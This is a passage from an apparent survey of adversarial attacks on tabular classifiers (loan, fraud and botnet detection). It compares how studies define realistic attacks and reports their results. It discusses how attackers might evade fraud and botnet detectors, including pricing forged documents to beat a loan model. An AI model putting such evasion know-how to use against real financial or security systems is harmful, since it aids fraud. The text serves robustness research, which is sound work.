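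Because one-hot blocks make the matrix impossible to invert, the distance uses only its $m$ largest eigenvalues. With these in a matrix $S_m$ and the eigenvectors in $V$, it is

$$\mathcal{D}(x',x)=(x'-x)^\top V S_m^{-1}V^{-1}(x'-x).$$

Here $S_m^{-1}$ has zeros in place of the discarded eigenvalues. The effect depends on $m$. For age and years in work, if we keep only the larger eigenvalue, the penalty for moving each column half a standard deviation across the band falls from 10 to zero, while the penalty for the same move along the band stays at 0.26. The tightest relations in a table have the smallest eigenvalues, so truncation removes them first.

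A second weakness affects M-Attack's own example of the 18-year-old parent. The distance $\mathcal{D}(x',x)$ depends only on the difference between the two records. Suppose the data has only two columns, age and whether the applicant is a parent, and that parents at the bank average 45.5 years old and everyone else 35.5. Switching an applicant to "parent" then gives a distance of 5.4 whether she is 18 or 35.

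The distance from the *average* record does distinguish the two. Its square rises from 4.9 to 11.3 for the 18-year-old and from 0.8 to 2.7 for the 35-year-old. Xu and colleagues also define this distance, but they penalise the distance from the original record instead. They argue from the triangle inequality that a record that starts near the data and moves a short way can't end up very far from it. That is correct, but it only limits how far from the data the record can end up, and doesn't show which of two equally long moves ends among real applicants. The budget of Erdemir and colleagues has the same limitation. In Xu and colleagues' tests, strong penalties brought the attacked records closer to the clean data by a separate estimate of density, so the penalty evidently helps on average.

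### Attacking inside an autoencoder

Unlike a covariance matrix, a neural network can capture curved relations and relations among many columns. He and colleagues (2025) attack the numbers $z$ that an encoder produces from a record, as Stutz and colleagues did with images. The encoder is half of a variational autoencoder (VAE), and the possible values of $z$ make up the latent space. For Adult, which has 12 columns, $z$ has 16 entries, so the network doesn't compress the table in the ordinary sense. For German Credit, which has 19 columns, $z$ has eight entries.

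The encoder looks up an embedding for each category, joins the embeddings to the numerical columns, and computes a mean $\mu_z$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_z$ for every entry of $z$. During training it adds random noise, $z=\mu_z+\sigma_z\odot\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ comes from a standard bell curve. The decoder turns $z$ back into a value for each numerical column and a list of probabilities for each categorical one. A small classifier $h$ also predicts the label from $z$. Training minimises

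$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|x^{\text{num}}-\tilde x^{\text{num}}\|^2+L_{\text{cat}}(x^{\text{cat}},\tilde x^{\text{cat}})\big]+\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)+\alpha\,L_{\text{cls}}(h(z),y).$$

The first two terms measure the decoder's error in rebuilding the record, using cross-entropy for the categorical features. The third, the KL divergence, keeps the distribution of each record's $z$ close to a standard normal distribution, so that nearby points should decode to similar records. The last term separates the classes. He and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ between 0.0001 and 0.01.

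With the VAE trained, the attack applies a version of the Carlini–Wagner formula to $z$:

$$\min_\delta\ \lambda\,\max\Big(f(\tilde x)_y-\max_{i\ne y}f(\tilde x)_i+\kappa,\ 0\Big)+\|\delta\|_2^2,\qquad \tilde x=\text{dec}(z+\delta).$$

Here $f$ gives the target model's raw scores, and $\kappa$ is again the margin. The attack encodes the record as its mean $\mu_z$, sets $\delta$ to zero, and then repeatedly decodes, scores and adjusts $\delta$ by gradient descent. It stops after 300 rounds or when $\delta$ has almost stopped changing. Finally, it decodes $z+\delta$ and picks the most probable category in each categorical column, so the result never contains a fraction of a category.

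He and colleagues report that their method produces fewer outliers than FGSM and PGD on most of their tables, but usually succeeds less often on tables that the VAE reconstructs poorly. The method can only be as realistic as its decoder. Even with $\delta=0$, the decoder may not return the original record. It restored 98.6% of the category values in Adult. If errors in the eight categorical columns were independent, about one record in ten would have a changed category before the attack began. In German Credit it restored 73.9%, and under the same assumption fewer than 4% of records would keep all eleven categories.

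He and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on reconstruction quality, which they say suffers on German Credit because 1,000 rows are too few to train a VAE well. They recommend the method where there is enough data. They also compared the VAE with another type of generator, a generative adversarial network, which restored only 11.6% of Adult's categories. That result supports their choice of a VAE, but it doesn't help someone who has only a small table to attack.

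### Changes that spread over many columns

Each entry of $z$ can influence every column, so a small move in latent space may change much of the record. On Adult, the attack changed an average of 4.66 of the twelve columns.

Some of this is what density requires. An attacker who makes an applicant older should make her time in work longer too, and an attack that changes only one column will often break a relation with another. But He and colleagues consider changing few columns part of being imperceptible, so they tried three ways to limit the spread:

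- A smooth approximation to the number of changed columns left the average between 4.65 and 4.88, whatever weight they gave it.
- A greedy search that undid unnecessary changes afterwards helped in only one combination of table and model.
- An $\ell_1$ penalty cut the average to 4.55 at its strongest setting, while the share of successful attacks fell from 51% to 29%.

They infer that most of the changes are necessary, and argue that the VAE already has an "inherent sparsity" because it encodes related columns together. Rounding error in the decoder's output would explain the results at least as well. Adult has four numerical columns, and a decoder that outputs continuous values will almost never reproduce them exactly. If every small difference counts as a change, those four columns account for most of the 4.66, and no penalty on the attack could remove those differences.

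The smooth approximation replaces the count with $\sum_i\text{sigmoid}(20\,|\tilde x_i-x_i|-0.1)$, and the sigmoid is almost flat once a column has moved by 0.3. The approximation therefore does little to pull columns that have changed a lot back toward their original values. A fairer test would copy over the original values wherever the decoder's output is close enough before counting the changes.

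### A smooth surface through separate categories

The latent-space attack also relies on a continuous space, which doesn't suit categories. An attack can move smoothly from the code of a dependant living with family to the code of a parent who owns a home. Along the way, the most probable status switches from "dependant" to "parent", and the most probable housing switches from "lives with family" to "owns". Unless both switch at the same point, the records in between are either dependants who own homes or parents living with family. Choosing the most probable category rules out values between categories but not these combinations, because it treats each column separately. Good training can shorten the stretch between the switches, but an attack that searches for weak spots in the model may well stop there.

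*HARPOON* (Shankar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explicitly states the assumption behind this picture. It presents a diffusion model rather than an attack. The model learns to remove noise from records, which lets it generate new ones, and it steers the generated records toward conditions such as an age range. The theory assumes that the data lies on a smooth, connected manifold that looks flat close up. The bank's applications don't meet this assumption because they fall on eight separate sheets.

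Shankar and colleagues extend the theory to categories by letting each categorical value be any mixture of probabilities, which fills the gaps between the sheets. They concede that this continuous approximation "may be suboptimal", but they prove that if the model's denoising step projects a record straight onto the manifold, the gradient of *any* differentiable loss used for steering runs along the manifold. A user can therefore train on continuous noise and still steer with a loss that suits discrete columns, such as cross-entropy.

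The theorem allows a wider choice of losses, but it assumes a manifold and doesn't establish that categories lie on one. With the numerical columns held fixed, the valid one-hot vectors are isolated points, so a gradient has no valid direction to follow from any of them.

The experiments give the reply only limited support. With a quarter of the entries missing, adding a cross-entropy term to HARPOON's usual absolute-error loss slightly lowered its accuracy at filling in categories in all three mixed tables (from 69.4% to 69.3% on Adult). But HARPOON was often the most accurate of the compared methods on categories, so a generator based on an inaccurate picture of the data can still be useful.

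Density is still a usable criterion for categorical data. The probability that a dependant owns a home, for example, can be defined without a continuous surface. An attacker could search over whole combinations of categories and use gradients only for the numerical columns within each combination.

### Limiting the fall in likelihood

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure*, come closer to the original condition on $p(x+\delta)$. They learn a structural causal model, a diagram of arrows that shows which columns depend on which, together with a formula for each column. The joint distribution then becomes a product,

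$$p(x)=\prod_j p(x_j\mid\text{parents of }x_j),$$

where the parents of a column are the columns with arrows pointing to it. The attack may change the record only if

$$-\log p(x+\delta)+\log p(x)\le\gamma.$$

This method compares the likelihood of the altered record with that of the original, so it can distinguish an 18-year-old parent from a 35-year-old one. The networks that predict each column can also learn nonlinear relationships. Because the limit is relative, the attack can alter a genuine but unusual applicant's record without having to make it typical.

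When the attack changes a column, the columns that depend on it change too. If the diagram has an arrow from age to years in work, raising an applicant's age by five years raises her time in work by about 4.75 years. The attack then adjusts both columns further to increase the error. During the search, a categorical column can hold a mixture of categories. At the end, the attack rounds each mixture to its most probable category. Because rounding can spoil a record, the attack checks the finished record again and keeps it only if it still fools the model and stays within $\gamma$.

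Zhou and colleagues criticise VAE-based attacks for using undirected associations, which they say can produce records that are statistically likely but make no sense. Direction matters for deciding which columns should change when another one does, but it matters less for the likelihood. The probability of an age times the probability of a working life given that age equals the probability of that working life times the probability of the age given it. Data alone often can't show the direction either. If two columns follow a joint normal distribution, for example, both directions fit equally well.

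Unlike the mixed Mahalanobis distance, the likelihood can separate impossible combinations from rare ones. Suppose the learned model gives dependants a one-in-a-thousand chance of owning a home. Changing our single tenant into a parent living with family then lowers the log-likelihood by 3.2, and changing her into a dependant who owns a home lowers it by 7.4, so a $\gamma$ of 5 allows the first change and rules out the second. But the one-in-a-thousand figure is a guess about a combination with no examples. Even if one dependant in a hundred owned a home, a bank with 150 dependants on file would have about a one-in-five chance of finding no owners among them.

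## The view that attacks should obey the rules of the table

If none of the dependants in a bank's records own a home, the bank can only estimate how likely such a record is. But if it lends only for 36 or 60 months, software can reject an application for 40 months without comparing it to any others. Software can also reject an age of −3 or a total that doesn't match its parts. The main argument for judging attacks by rules is that two people who test a record against the same rule get the same answer, whereas two density models may disagree about it.

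Another argument is practical. A system that takes in applications presumably checks types, ranges and some relations between fields before it runs a model. A record that fails these checks never reaches the model, so the attack achieves nothing.

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* writes the idea as a set of allowed changes,

$$\Delta(x)=\{\delta:\ \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\ \text{ and }\ x+\delta\models\Omega\},$$

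where $\Omega$ is the list of rules and $\models$ means "satisfies". Rules that relate columns can use arithmetic as well as comparisons. The density $p$ doesn't appear.

### Turning a rule into a penalty or a repair

A gradient attack can't follow a yes-or-no test. CPGD (constrained projected gradient descent), an earlier attack by Simonetto and colleagues, therefore converts each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record obeys the rule and grows as the record moves away from it:

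| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| $a=b$ | $\lvert a-b\rvert$ |
| $a\le b$ | $\max(0,\ a-b)$ |
| Rule 1 and rule 2 | the sum of their penalties |
| Rule 1 or rule 2 | the smaller of their penalties |

The attack then maximises the model's loss minus all the penalties. For a loan term that must be 36 or 60 months, a value of 40 has a penalty of 4.

The monthly instalment on a loan is a more interesting case. It depends on the amount $P$, the monthly interest rate $r$ and the number of months $n$:

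$$I=\frac{P\,r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}},\qquad\text{with penalty}\qquad \left|\,I-\frac{P\,r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}\right|.$$

A loan of \$10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of \$332.14. If an attack lowers the amount to \$9,000 and the instalment to \$280, the penalty is 18.93, the difference between \$280 and the correct instalment of \$298.93.

Following the penalty's gradient moves the instalment toward the correct value but rarely reaches it. With steps of \$5, the instalment rises from \$280 to \$295, then overshoots to \$300, and the penalty pushes it back to \$295. Smaller steps only reduce the error. A repair removes it by calculating the right-hand side of the formula and writing the result, \$298.93, into the instalment column.

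Repair also has a weakness, because the attack computes its step without accounting for the repair that follows. Suppose that raising the amount by \$1,000 would raise the attack's objective by 0.10 with the instalment fixed, but each extra dollar of instalment lowers it by 0.01. The attack raises the amount, the repair adds \$33 to the instalment, and the objective falls by 0.23. A smaller step in the same direction would also lower it. An attacker could avoid this by substituting the instalment formula into the model before computing the gradient, so that the slope for the amount includes its effect on the instalment.

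### Changing dependent columns together

Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, build this kind of dependence into the attack's steps. They group columns that have to change together into families, each with one representative column. The attack works as follows:

1. It finds the changeable column with the steepest slope.
2. If that column belongs to a family, the attack changes the family's representative and recalculates the other members.
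3. If the total change exceeds the budget, it halves the step and tries again.
4. If the column has no family, the attack takes an ordinary gradient step and projects the result back into the budget.
5. It repeats this until the model gives the wrong answer or the rounds run out.

Each kind of relation has its own update rule. For a ratio, the attack changes the numerator, keeps the denominator fixed and recalculates the ratio. If it cuts an applicant's debt from \$20,000 to \$15,000 and her income is \$40,000, it sets her debt-to-income ratio to 0.375. For summary statistics, it recalculates the average from the new total and checks whether the added value is a new minimum or maximum.

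Chernikova and Oprea tested the method on CTU-13, a dataset of network traffic from a Czech university that includes traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers). The model's input is 756 columns summarising a computer's traffic in one-minute windows, and the attacker can change 432 of them, but only by adding traffic. The attack succeeded 99% of the time at an $\ell_2$ distance of 16. At distances above 10, it never added more than 12 connections. Attacks that chose columns at random did poorly.

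The model's performance fell sharply at distances above 8. On clean data, it had a 98% chance of rating a random malicious computer as more suspicious than a random harmless one. That chance fell to 93% at a distance of 8, 77% at 10 and 12% at 12.

One successful attack added 12 connections on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. The log entry for these connections shows 87 packets of 1,292 bytes sent over seven minutes, with nothing received. Each packet is below the limit of 1,500 bytes, so the traffic obeys the rules. It is still odd, because a TCP connection normally opens only after the other side replies. The university's logs contain at least one similar one-sided record, so such traffic isn't impossible.

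Fraud models add another complication because many of their columns summarise other rows. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023), a study from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, gives the example of a count of a card's transactions in the last 24 hours. If an attack changes the count directly from 5 to 12, seven other transactions have to move into that window, which changes their summary columns too.

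Melo and colleagues avoid this by attacking the raw transaction and then updating the summary columns to match. Some of these updates are exact. For example, if spending on a card over the last hour totals 1,200, including a current transaction of 100, lowering that transaction to 50 lowers the total to 1,150. Ratios and similar columns are then recalculated from the new total.

Changing the time of a transaction is harder because it changes which rows each summary includes. Recomputing everything would be slow, so Melo and colleagues estimate the new values. For a busy merchant, they look up the summary's average value in the new time period. For a single card with few transactions, they train a regression model to predict how the summary changes. They drop the columns these models predict poorly, which barely affects the fraud model's accuracy. Because the new values are estimates, the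 altered record may not correspond exactly to any real sequence of transactions.

They also used the data's distribution where rules would have been hard to write. When the attack changes a location, it picks latitude and longitude together from areas with enough transactions. When it switches to another card, it copies all the features of a real card, because some card details depend on the issuer.

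They attacked a boosted tree model with about 250 engineered columns, so they searched for attacks instead of following a gradient. Random search succeeded between 20% and 80% of the time, depending on the budget, and greedy search usually did better. Moderate attacks cut the model's performance by about 30%, and very strong ones reduced it to random guessing. Training on attacked records prevented most of this loss, but lowered performance on clean data by 4% to 7%.

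### Rules mined from the data

*CaFA* tries to automate writing the rules for each table. It uses denial constraints, which list conditions that can't all hold for a pair of records. For example, two loans can't have the same rate and term if one has a larger amount but a smaller instalment. Mining software searches the training data for such constraints and accepts a constraint even if up to 1% of the records violate it, so one mistyped record doesn't rule out a useful constraint.

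To test an altered record, *CaFA* compares it with training records one pair at a time. Checking every pair against every constraint would take too long, since there are thousands of records and many constraints, so it keeps only the highest-ranked constraints and, for each, the training records that fit it best.

The attack has three stages. The first, TabPGD, adapts PGD to tables:

- It scales each step to the column's range.
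- It rounds whole-number columns after every step.
- It adds up the gradients for each category over all steps and picks the category with the largest total, so small pushes toward a category can build up.

The second stage repeats the attack, each time freezing the column that contributes least, so that the final record differs in as few columns as possible. In the third stage, a constraint solver (a program that finds values satisfying a list of logical conditions) repairs the record. The solver may change up to half the columns, and a binary search looks for the smallest number that works.

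Sheatsley and colleagues had earlier used another kind of mined rule and found low attack success rates, which they took as evidence that such rules make models more robust. With those same rules, TabPGD succeeded 87.6% of the time, compared with at most 60.0% before, so the earlier low rates were at least partly due to a weaker attack.

*CaFA* measures the completeness of its rules as the share of genuine test records that satisfy all of them. To measure soundness, a person writes down some rules known to be true, and the software alters genuine records to break them. Soundness is the share of these altered records that the mined rules reject. A high soundness score is encouraging, but it only covers the kinds of errors that someone thought to write rules for.

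With a tolerance of 1% per rule, many rules together can exclude a large share of genuine records. If 100 rules each independently exclude a random 1%, only about 37% of genuine records satisfy all of them. In practice, the same unusual records probably break several rules, so fewer would be excluded.

The miner can also miss strong relations that a covariance matrix picks up easily. At the invented bank, the simplest rule linking age and years in work is that an older applicant has never worked for less time than a younger one. About one pair of applicants in ten breaks this rule, so a miner with a 1% tolerance would reject it. The correlation would have to rise from 0.95 to above 0.9995 for the rule to pass.

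Denial constraints also can't express the instalment formula, because they compare values but don't add or multiply them. They can only require an instalment to fall between those of similar loans in the training data.

### Combining a gradient attack with a search

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* starts from rules that people wrote down. Its authors suspected that CPGD performed poorly because its step size followed a fixed schedule, it never checked whether it was making progress, and it could get stuck among invalid records. Their replacement, CAPGD (constrained adaptive PGD), runs as follows:

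1. It starts once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget.
2. It takes a step along the gradient of the loss minus the penalties, with an initial step size of $2\varepsilon$, and projects the result back into the budget.
3. It combines this step with the previous one, giving them weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and projects again.
4. It repairs every equality that has a single column on its left side, such as the instalment formula.
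5. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the objective, or if the best value hasn't improved since the last checkpoint and the step size hasn't changed.
6. It returns the record with the highest objective.

If a repair pushes a record outside the budget, the next round brings it back. To pass the final test, the record must fool the model, obey every rule and stay within the budget.

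The search attack, MOEVA, is slower but doesn't need a gradient. It keeps a population of altered records, combines and mutates them, and selects the best for the next generation. Its three objectives are a low probability for the correct class, a small change and a low total penalty. The full method, CAA, runs CAPGD first and uses MOEVA only on the records where CAPGD failed.

The experiments covered five types of neural network and four datasets:

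| Dataset | Task | Records | Columns | Relations between columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | Detecting phishing addresses | 11,430 | 63 | 14 |
| LCLD | Predicting loan defaults | 1,220,092 | 28 | 10 |
| WiDS | Predicting survival in intensive care | 91,713 | 186 | 30 |
| CTU-13 | Detecting botnets | 198,128 | 756 | 360 |

The budget was an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.5. Attacks targeted only the class that an attacker would want to escape, such as phishing addresses or loans that would default. If an attack produced a record that broke a rule, it counted as a failure. These are some of the accuracies that the networks kept, in per cent:

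| Dataset and network | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 91.9 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 |
| LCLD, RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| LCLD, STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| WiDS, TabNet | 79.7 | 76.0 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 |
| CTU-13, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CTU-13, TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |

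In the paper's headline result, shown in the first row, accuracy fell 81 points more than with earlier gradient attacks, the largest gap in the study. STG networks were much more resistant. Still, CAPGD succeeded on every record where the earlier gradient attacks did, and on 6,597 where they failed. Running CAPGD first also made CAA up to five times as fast as MOEVA alone.

Removing parts of CAPGD one at a time showed that the adaptive step size often mattered most. Without it, TabNet's accuracy under attack on WiDS was 42.3% instead of 10.2%. Both starting points helped. Repair made a difference only on the loan data, where TabNet's accuracy was 30.4% without repair and 6.3% with it.

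CAPGD produced no successful attacks on CTU-13. Two of the dataset's rules, which involve 90 columns, each require one sum of columns to equal another. The repair step can't fix violations of these rules because neither side is a single column. Another 324 rules put statistics in order, for example by requiring a minimum to be no larger than a maximum. Removing any one group of rules didn't make the attack succeed. When only a tenth of the ordering rules were kept and all other rules were dropped, CAPGD reduced TabNet's accuracy to 43.0%. With half of the ordering rules kept, accuracy was 84.5%.

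Chernikova and Oprea had succeeded 99% of the time on the same kind of traffic summaries. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the models and budgets differ. But much of the difference is probably because Chernikova and Oprea's method adds whole connections and updates the affected columns together, so it doesn't have to repair hundreds of broken rules.

The high accuracy on CTU-13 is also weak evidence that the networks are robust. When MOEVA ran for 1,000 generations instead of 100, the RLN network's accuracy under CAA fell from 94.0% to zero. TabTransformer and STG stayed above 95%, but a better search might have lowered their accuracy too.

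### Foundation models for tables

TabPFNv2 and TabICL are networks pretrained on large numbers of synthetic tables. To make predictions for a new table, they take some of its labelled rows as input, without any further training. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked both with CAPGD and CAA. They used the same budget of 0.5 and three of the four datasets, since CTU-13 has too many columns for these models. They didn't use *CaFA*, because its rule miner couldn't handle that many constraints. These are the accuracies on the attacked class, with a boosted tree model, XGBoost, for comparison:

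| Dataset | Model | No attack | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | TabPFNv2 | 59.7% | 22.4% | 9.0% |
| | TabICL | 59.6% | 18.5% | 10.2% |
| | XGBoost | 67.9% | – | 10.3% |
| URL | TabPFNv2 | 97.1% | 47.6% | 25.2% |
| | TabICL | 96.7% | 82.9% | 20.2% |
| | XGBoost | 97.4% | – | 16.3% |
| WiDS | TabPFNv2 | 70.7% | 49.2% | 30.8% |
| | TabICL | 75.5% | 38.2% | 30.5% |
| | XGBoost | 80.4% | – | 35.7% |

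Djilani and colleagues conclude that foundation models are generally more vulnerable than the best specialised ones. This holds against STG, which kept 52.6% on LCLD, 56.9% on URL and 63.6% on WiDS. The comparison with XGBoost is mixed, as both foundation models did better on URL.

An attacker may not need access to the foundation model. Djilani and colleagues built attacks on a VIME network using the loan data, then tried them on TabPFNv2 and TabICL. Accuracy fell to 9.9% for TabPFNv2 and 8.8% for TabICL. Attacking the two models directly worked about as well.

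### Feasible but unlikely records

These numbers show that attacks can fool many models without breaking the listed rules, but they don't measure how often anyone would submit such records. Suppose an applicant with a monthly income of \$1,000 asks to borrow \$35,000 at 1% a month over 36 months. The instalment is \$1,162.50, as the formula requires, which is more than she earns in a month. The record still counts as feasible unless someone has also written a rule relating instalments to income.

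More rules would help, but people can write only a limited number of them. The 28 columns of the loan data form 378 pairs, and the researchers listed ten relations. Most pairs probably don't need a rule, and many of the remaining relations are tendencies that no rule could state exactly.

Even a correct rule may catch only some of the drift. At the invented bank, the rule that nobody starts work before 14 requires the gap between age and years in work to be at least 14. The average gap is 22. Compare two attacks on every applicant:

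| Change | Average gap | Share breaking the rule | Share above the 95% density threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years younger, five more years in work | 12 | 74% | 82% |
| Five years older, five fewer years in work | 32 | almost none | 82% |

The two attacks move the applicants' records equally far from the band where the data lie. The rule rejects most records from the first attack but almost none from the second, because it allows applicants to have started work late.

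A mined rule can have the opposite fault and reject genuine records. Suppose a miner looks for forbidden pairs of categories and allows exceptions in up to 1% of records. At the invented bank, dependants who rent and parents who live with family each make up 1% of applications, so the miner could forbid both pairs.

Rules written by people can also depend on the sample. In the loan data, the lower and upper bounds of each column are the smallest and largest values in the training set. This is nearly harmless with 915,000 training records. If the columns are continuous and new applicants resemble old ones, at most about one new record in 16,000 would fall outside any of the bounds. In a table of 1,000 records with 20 numerical columns, as many as one in 25 could. And if the lender raises its maximum loan, the old bound becomes wrong however many records it came from. Chernikova and Oprea take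 their packet limit from the network protocol but their allowed connection times from the training data.

### The rules that someone enforces

A defender of rules could reply that an attacker only has to satisfy the checks that exist. If a bank's software accepts an application from an 18-year-old parent, a test that excludes the record because such applicants are rare would miss an attack that works. On this argument, a rule belongs in the test if something enforces it, whether or not it describes the data well.

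There are at least three ways to enforce a rule. Software can reject a record, such as one with a loan term of 40 months. It can also calculate a column, such as the instalment, so the attacker can't enter a false value. Or the physical system can make a violation impossible, as when network equipment can't carry a packet above a certain size. A pattern mined from the data, such as "dependants do not rent", isn't enforced in any of these ways, so it shouldn't limit the attacker.

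This reply is sound, but it requires knowing which rules a real system enforces, and most of the experiments above don't start from that knowledge. The rules for LCLD come from a public table of past loans and the researchers' understanding of its columns, not from the software that accepted the applications. If the lender checks less than they assumed, a real attacker has more freedom than CAPGD does, and if it checks more, some of the attacks counted as successful would fail.

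The checks may also include manual review. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* acknowledges that reviewers could stop an attack, and uses the $\ell_2$ distance from the original record as a proxy for what they would notice. Reviewers never see the original record, but they might well notice an instalment larger than the applicant's income.

A bank that uses an anomaly detector can reject a record because few others in the data resemble it. It can refuse the 45-year-old with thirteen years of work, even though her record satisfies every rule about working age.

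## The view that the attacker's costs matter more than resemblance to the data

Someone paying with a stolen card has little reason to make the payment look average. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) point out in *FRAUD-RLA* that investigators see only the few payments that a bank's software ranks as most suspicious, so a payment that gets past the software has succeeded. They conclude that a fraudster shouldn't bother trying to be imperceptible. The fraudster is limited instead by having only so many cards, which the bank may block, and by columns that summarise a card's past spending, which depend on a history the fraudster usually can't see.

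Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, define attacks by what each change costs the attacker and what success is worth. One of their examples is a fraudulent payment of \$200 from an Android phone. It is unclear whether switching to an iPhone would count as an imperceptible change, and a fraudster who could get \$2,000 past the detector instead wouldn't mind that the change was large. On this view, a record is a threat if it earns the attacker more than it costs to produce, whether or not it resembles the data.

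Researchers disagree about how much plausibility matters. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that 11 of 53 studies took it into account, while five others acknowledged it but challenged how strictly it should apply.

### A budget in money

The first version of the attack looks for a record $x'$ that satisfies

$$F(x')\neq y\qquad\text{and}\qquad c(x,x')\le\varepsilon,$$

where $F$ is the model's decision, $c$ is the cost of turning $x$ into $x'$, and $\varepsilon$ is now a sum of money. The attacker must also be able to submit $x'$. Raising a value can cost more than lowering it, and a change of category needs only a price, not a distance.

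A fixed budget treats a \$10 fraud and a \$1,000 fraud alike. The second version therefore replaces the budget with a minimum profit $m$:

$$g(x')-c(x,x')\ge m,$$

where $g$ is the gain from a successful attack.

Take the single tenant at the invented bank, leaving aside her age and years in work. As before, the model gives her 0.5 more points for being a dependant, 0.3 for being a parent, 0.8 for owning a home and 0.2 for living with family. This time she is only 0.5 points short. A relative will lend her an address for \$10, a forged birth certificate costs \$60, false proof that someone supports her costs \$200, and a forged title deed costs \$2,000. The loan is worth \$1,500 to her. Six combinations would get it:

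| Claim on the form | Points gained | Price | Profit | Share of the bank's applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent living with family | 0.5 | \$70 | \$1,430 | 1% |
| Dependant who rents | 0.5 | \$200 | \$1,300 | 1% |
| Dependant living with family | 0.7 | \$210 | \$1,290 | 14% |
| Single person who owns | 0.8 | \$2,000 | −\$500 | 12% |
| Parent who owns | 1.1 | \$2,060 | −\$560 | 30% |
| Dependant who owns | 1.3 | \$2,200 | −\$700 | 0% |

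The cheapest successful claim is one of the rarest. A test that allowed only combinations with a share of at least 2% would miss it, but would include the claim to be a parent who owns a home, which would lose the attacker money.

No honest dependant at this bank owns a home. A fraudster could still tick both boxes, but she has no reason to, because the forgeries would cost \$2,200. FGSM also produces a family status split between two categories, which she couldn't enter however much she spent, because the form doesn't offer it.

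A rare record can therefore be a legitimate test if an attacker could submit it, get it past the checks and profit from it. The bank also needs to handle rare records correctly for honest customers. If it receives 10,000 applications a year, about 100 come from parents living with family.

An unusual application may attract attention, and Kireev and colleagues suggest subtracting the expected loss from detection. If the bank refuses an application with probability $q$, the expected profit is $(1-q)g-c$. If the bank never refuses a dependant living with family, claiming to be a parent living with family is still more profitable unless $q$ for that claim exceeds 140/1,500, or about 9%. Rarity matters here only through its effect on $q$, whereas a strict density limit is equivalent to setting $q$ to 1 for every record below the limit.

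Kireev and colleagues find cheap attacks by linking any two records that differ in one column and searching from record to record. At each step, the search makes the change that raises the model's score most per dollar. Our tenant would first move in with family (0.2 points for \$10) and then become a parent (0.3 points for \$60). The search works on tree models, as do other searches over whole categories. On card payments, half of its successful attacks cost the minimum possible, but the average cost was 1.8 times the minimum and a few cost over 100 times the minimum.

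### What the changes cost and what they achieved

The experiments used about 600,000 card payments, 300,000 loan applications from Home Credit and 3,400 Twitter accounts, some of them bots. For the payments, the attacker could change three columns:

- The device type costs \$0.10, because software can fake it.
- The email domain costs \$0.20, because registering a new address takes more effort.
- The card type costs \$20, roughly the price of another card on a darknet market.

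On Home Credit, changing the hour of the application costs 10 cents and a phone number costs \$10. Temporarily transferring a car to someone else costs \$100, and a fake diploma or a change of family status costs \$1,000.

The cost of changing a feature need not be proportional to the size of the change. For example, applicants can raise their credit score by paying to share the credit of someone with a better score. Kireev and colleagues assume that each such deal costs \$10,000 and moves the score halfway to the maximum of 1. Going from 0.50 to 0.75 then costs the same as going from 0.90 to 0.95, although the first change is five times as large.

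With a budget of \$10, the attack succeeded on 45% of payments, averaged over three types of model. That budget is only enough to change the device and the email domain, which together cost 30 cents. With \$30, which is enough to change the card as well, the attack succeeded on 57%.

On Twitter, a budget of \$1,000 was enough to disguise 80% of accounts. But the success rate was only 22% when the attack could cost no more than it gained, counting each follower as a dollar.

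The Home Credit results are less informative about costs because Kireev and colleagues count the whole loan as gain. The average profit was therefore between \$400,000 and \$600,000, and a \$1,000 forgery would hardly deter an attacker who could gain that much.

A defender can also use a list of what each change costs the attacker to decide which columns to trust. Ignoring every column that the attacker could change lowered accuracy on Twitter accounts only from 77.5% to 77.3%. On Home Credit, accuracy fell from 68.0% to 55.6%, where guessing gives about 50%.

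They also trained models on attacked records. On Home Credit, training with the same dollar budget for every applicant did little against attackers seeking a profit, and in one setting raised their profit. Setting larger budgets for larger loans worked better.

The search is too slow for training, so they replace it with a form of PGD, which brings back half-categories. They price a change within a one-hot block at the cost of the column's cheapest switch times half the total change in the block. For our tenant's housing, the cheapest switch is the \$10 address, so switching to "owns" is also priced at \$10 instead of \$2,000. This estimate is cautious because it never exceeds the true price, but it makes the model defend against forgeries that hardly anyone would buy.

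### Columns that an expert would watch

In *LowProFool*, the attack by Ballet and colleagues, the price of a change is the attention it might attract. They assume that a loan officer checks important columns, such as income, more closely than minor ones, such as the number of pets. The attack therefore minimises

$$L(x+r,t)+\lambda\,\|v\odot r\|_2,$$

where $r$ is the change, $t$ is the label the attacker wants and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Each weight in $v$ is proportional to the absolute correlation between a column and the label. If income has a correlation of 0.4 with repayment and the number of pets has one of 0.02, a change in pets can be twenty times as large for the same penalty.

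Ballet and colleagues compared it with FGSM and with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. These are the results on German Credit:

| Attack | Success rate | Average change | Average weighted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LowProFool | 94% | 0.344 | 0.039 |
| DeepFool | 100% | 0.210 | 0.076 |
| FGSM | 19% | 19.69 | 5.683 |

LowProFool made larger changes than DeepFool but put them in columns with less weight. This is only weak evidence that an expert would miss them, because LowProFool minimises the same weighted measure that the comparison uses, and no experts took part.

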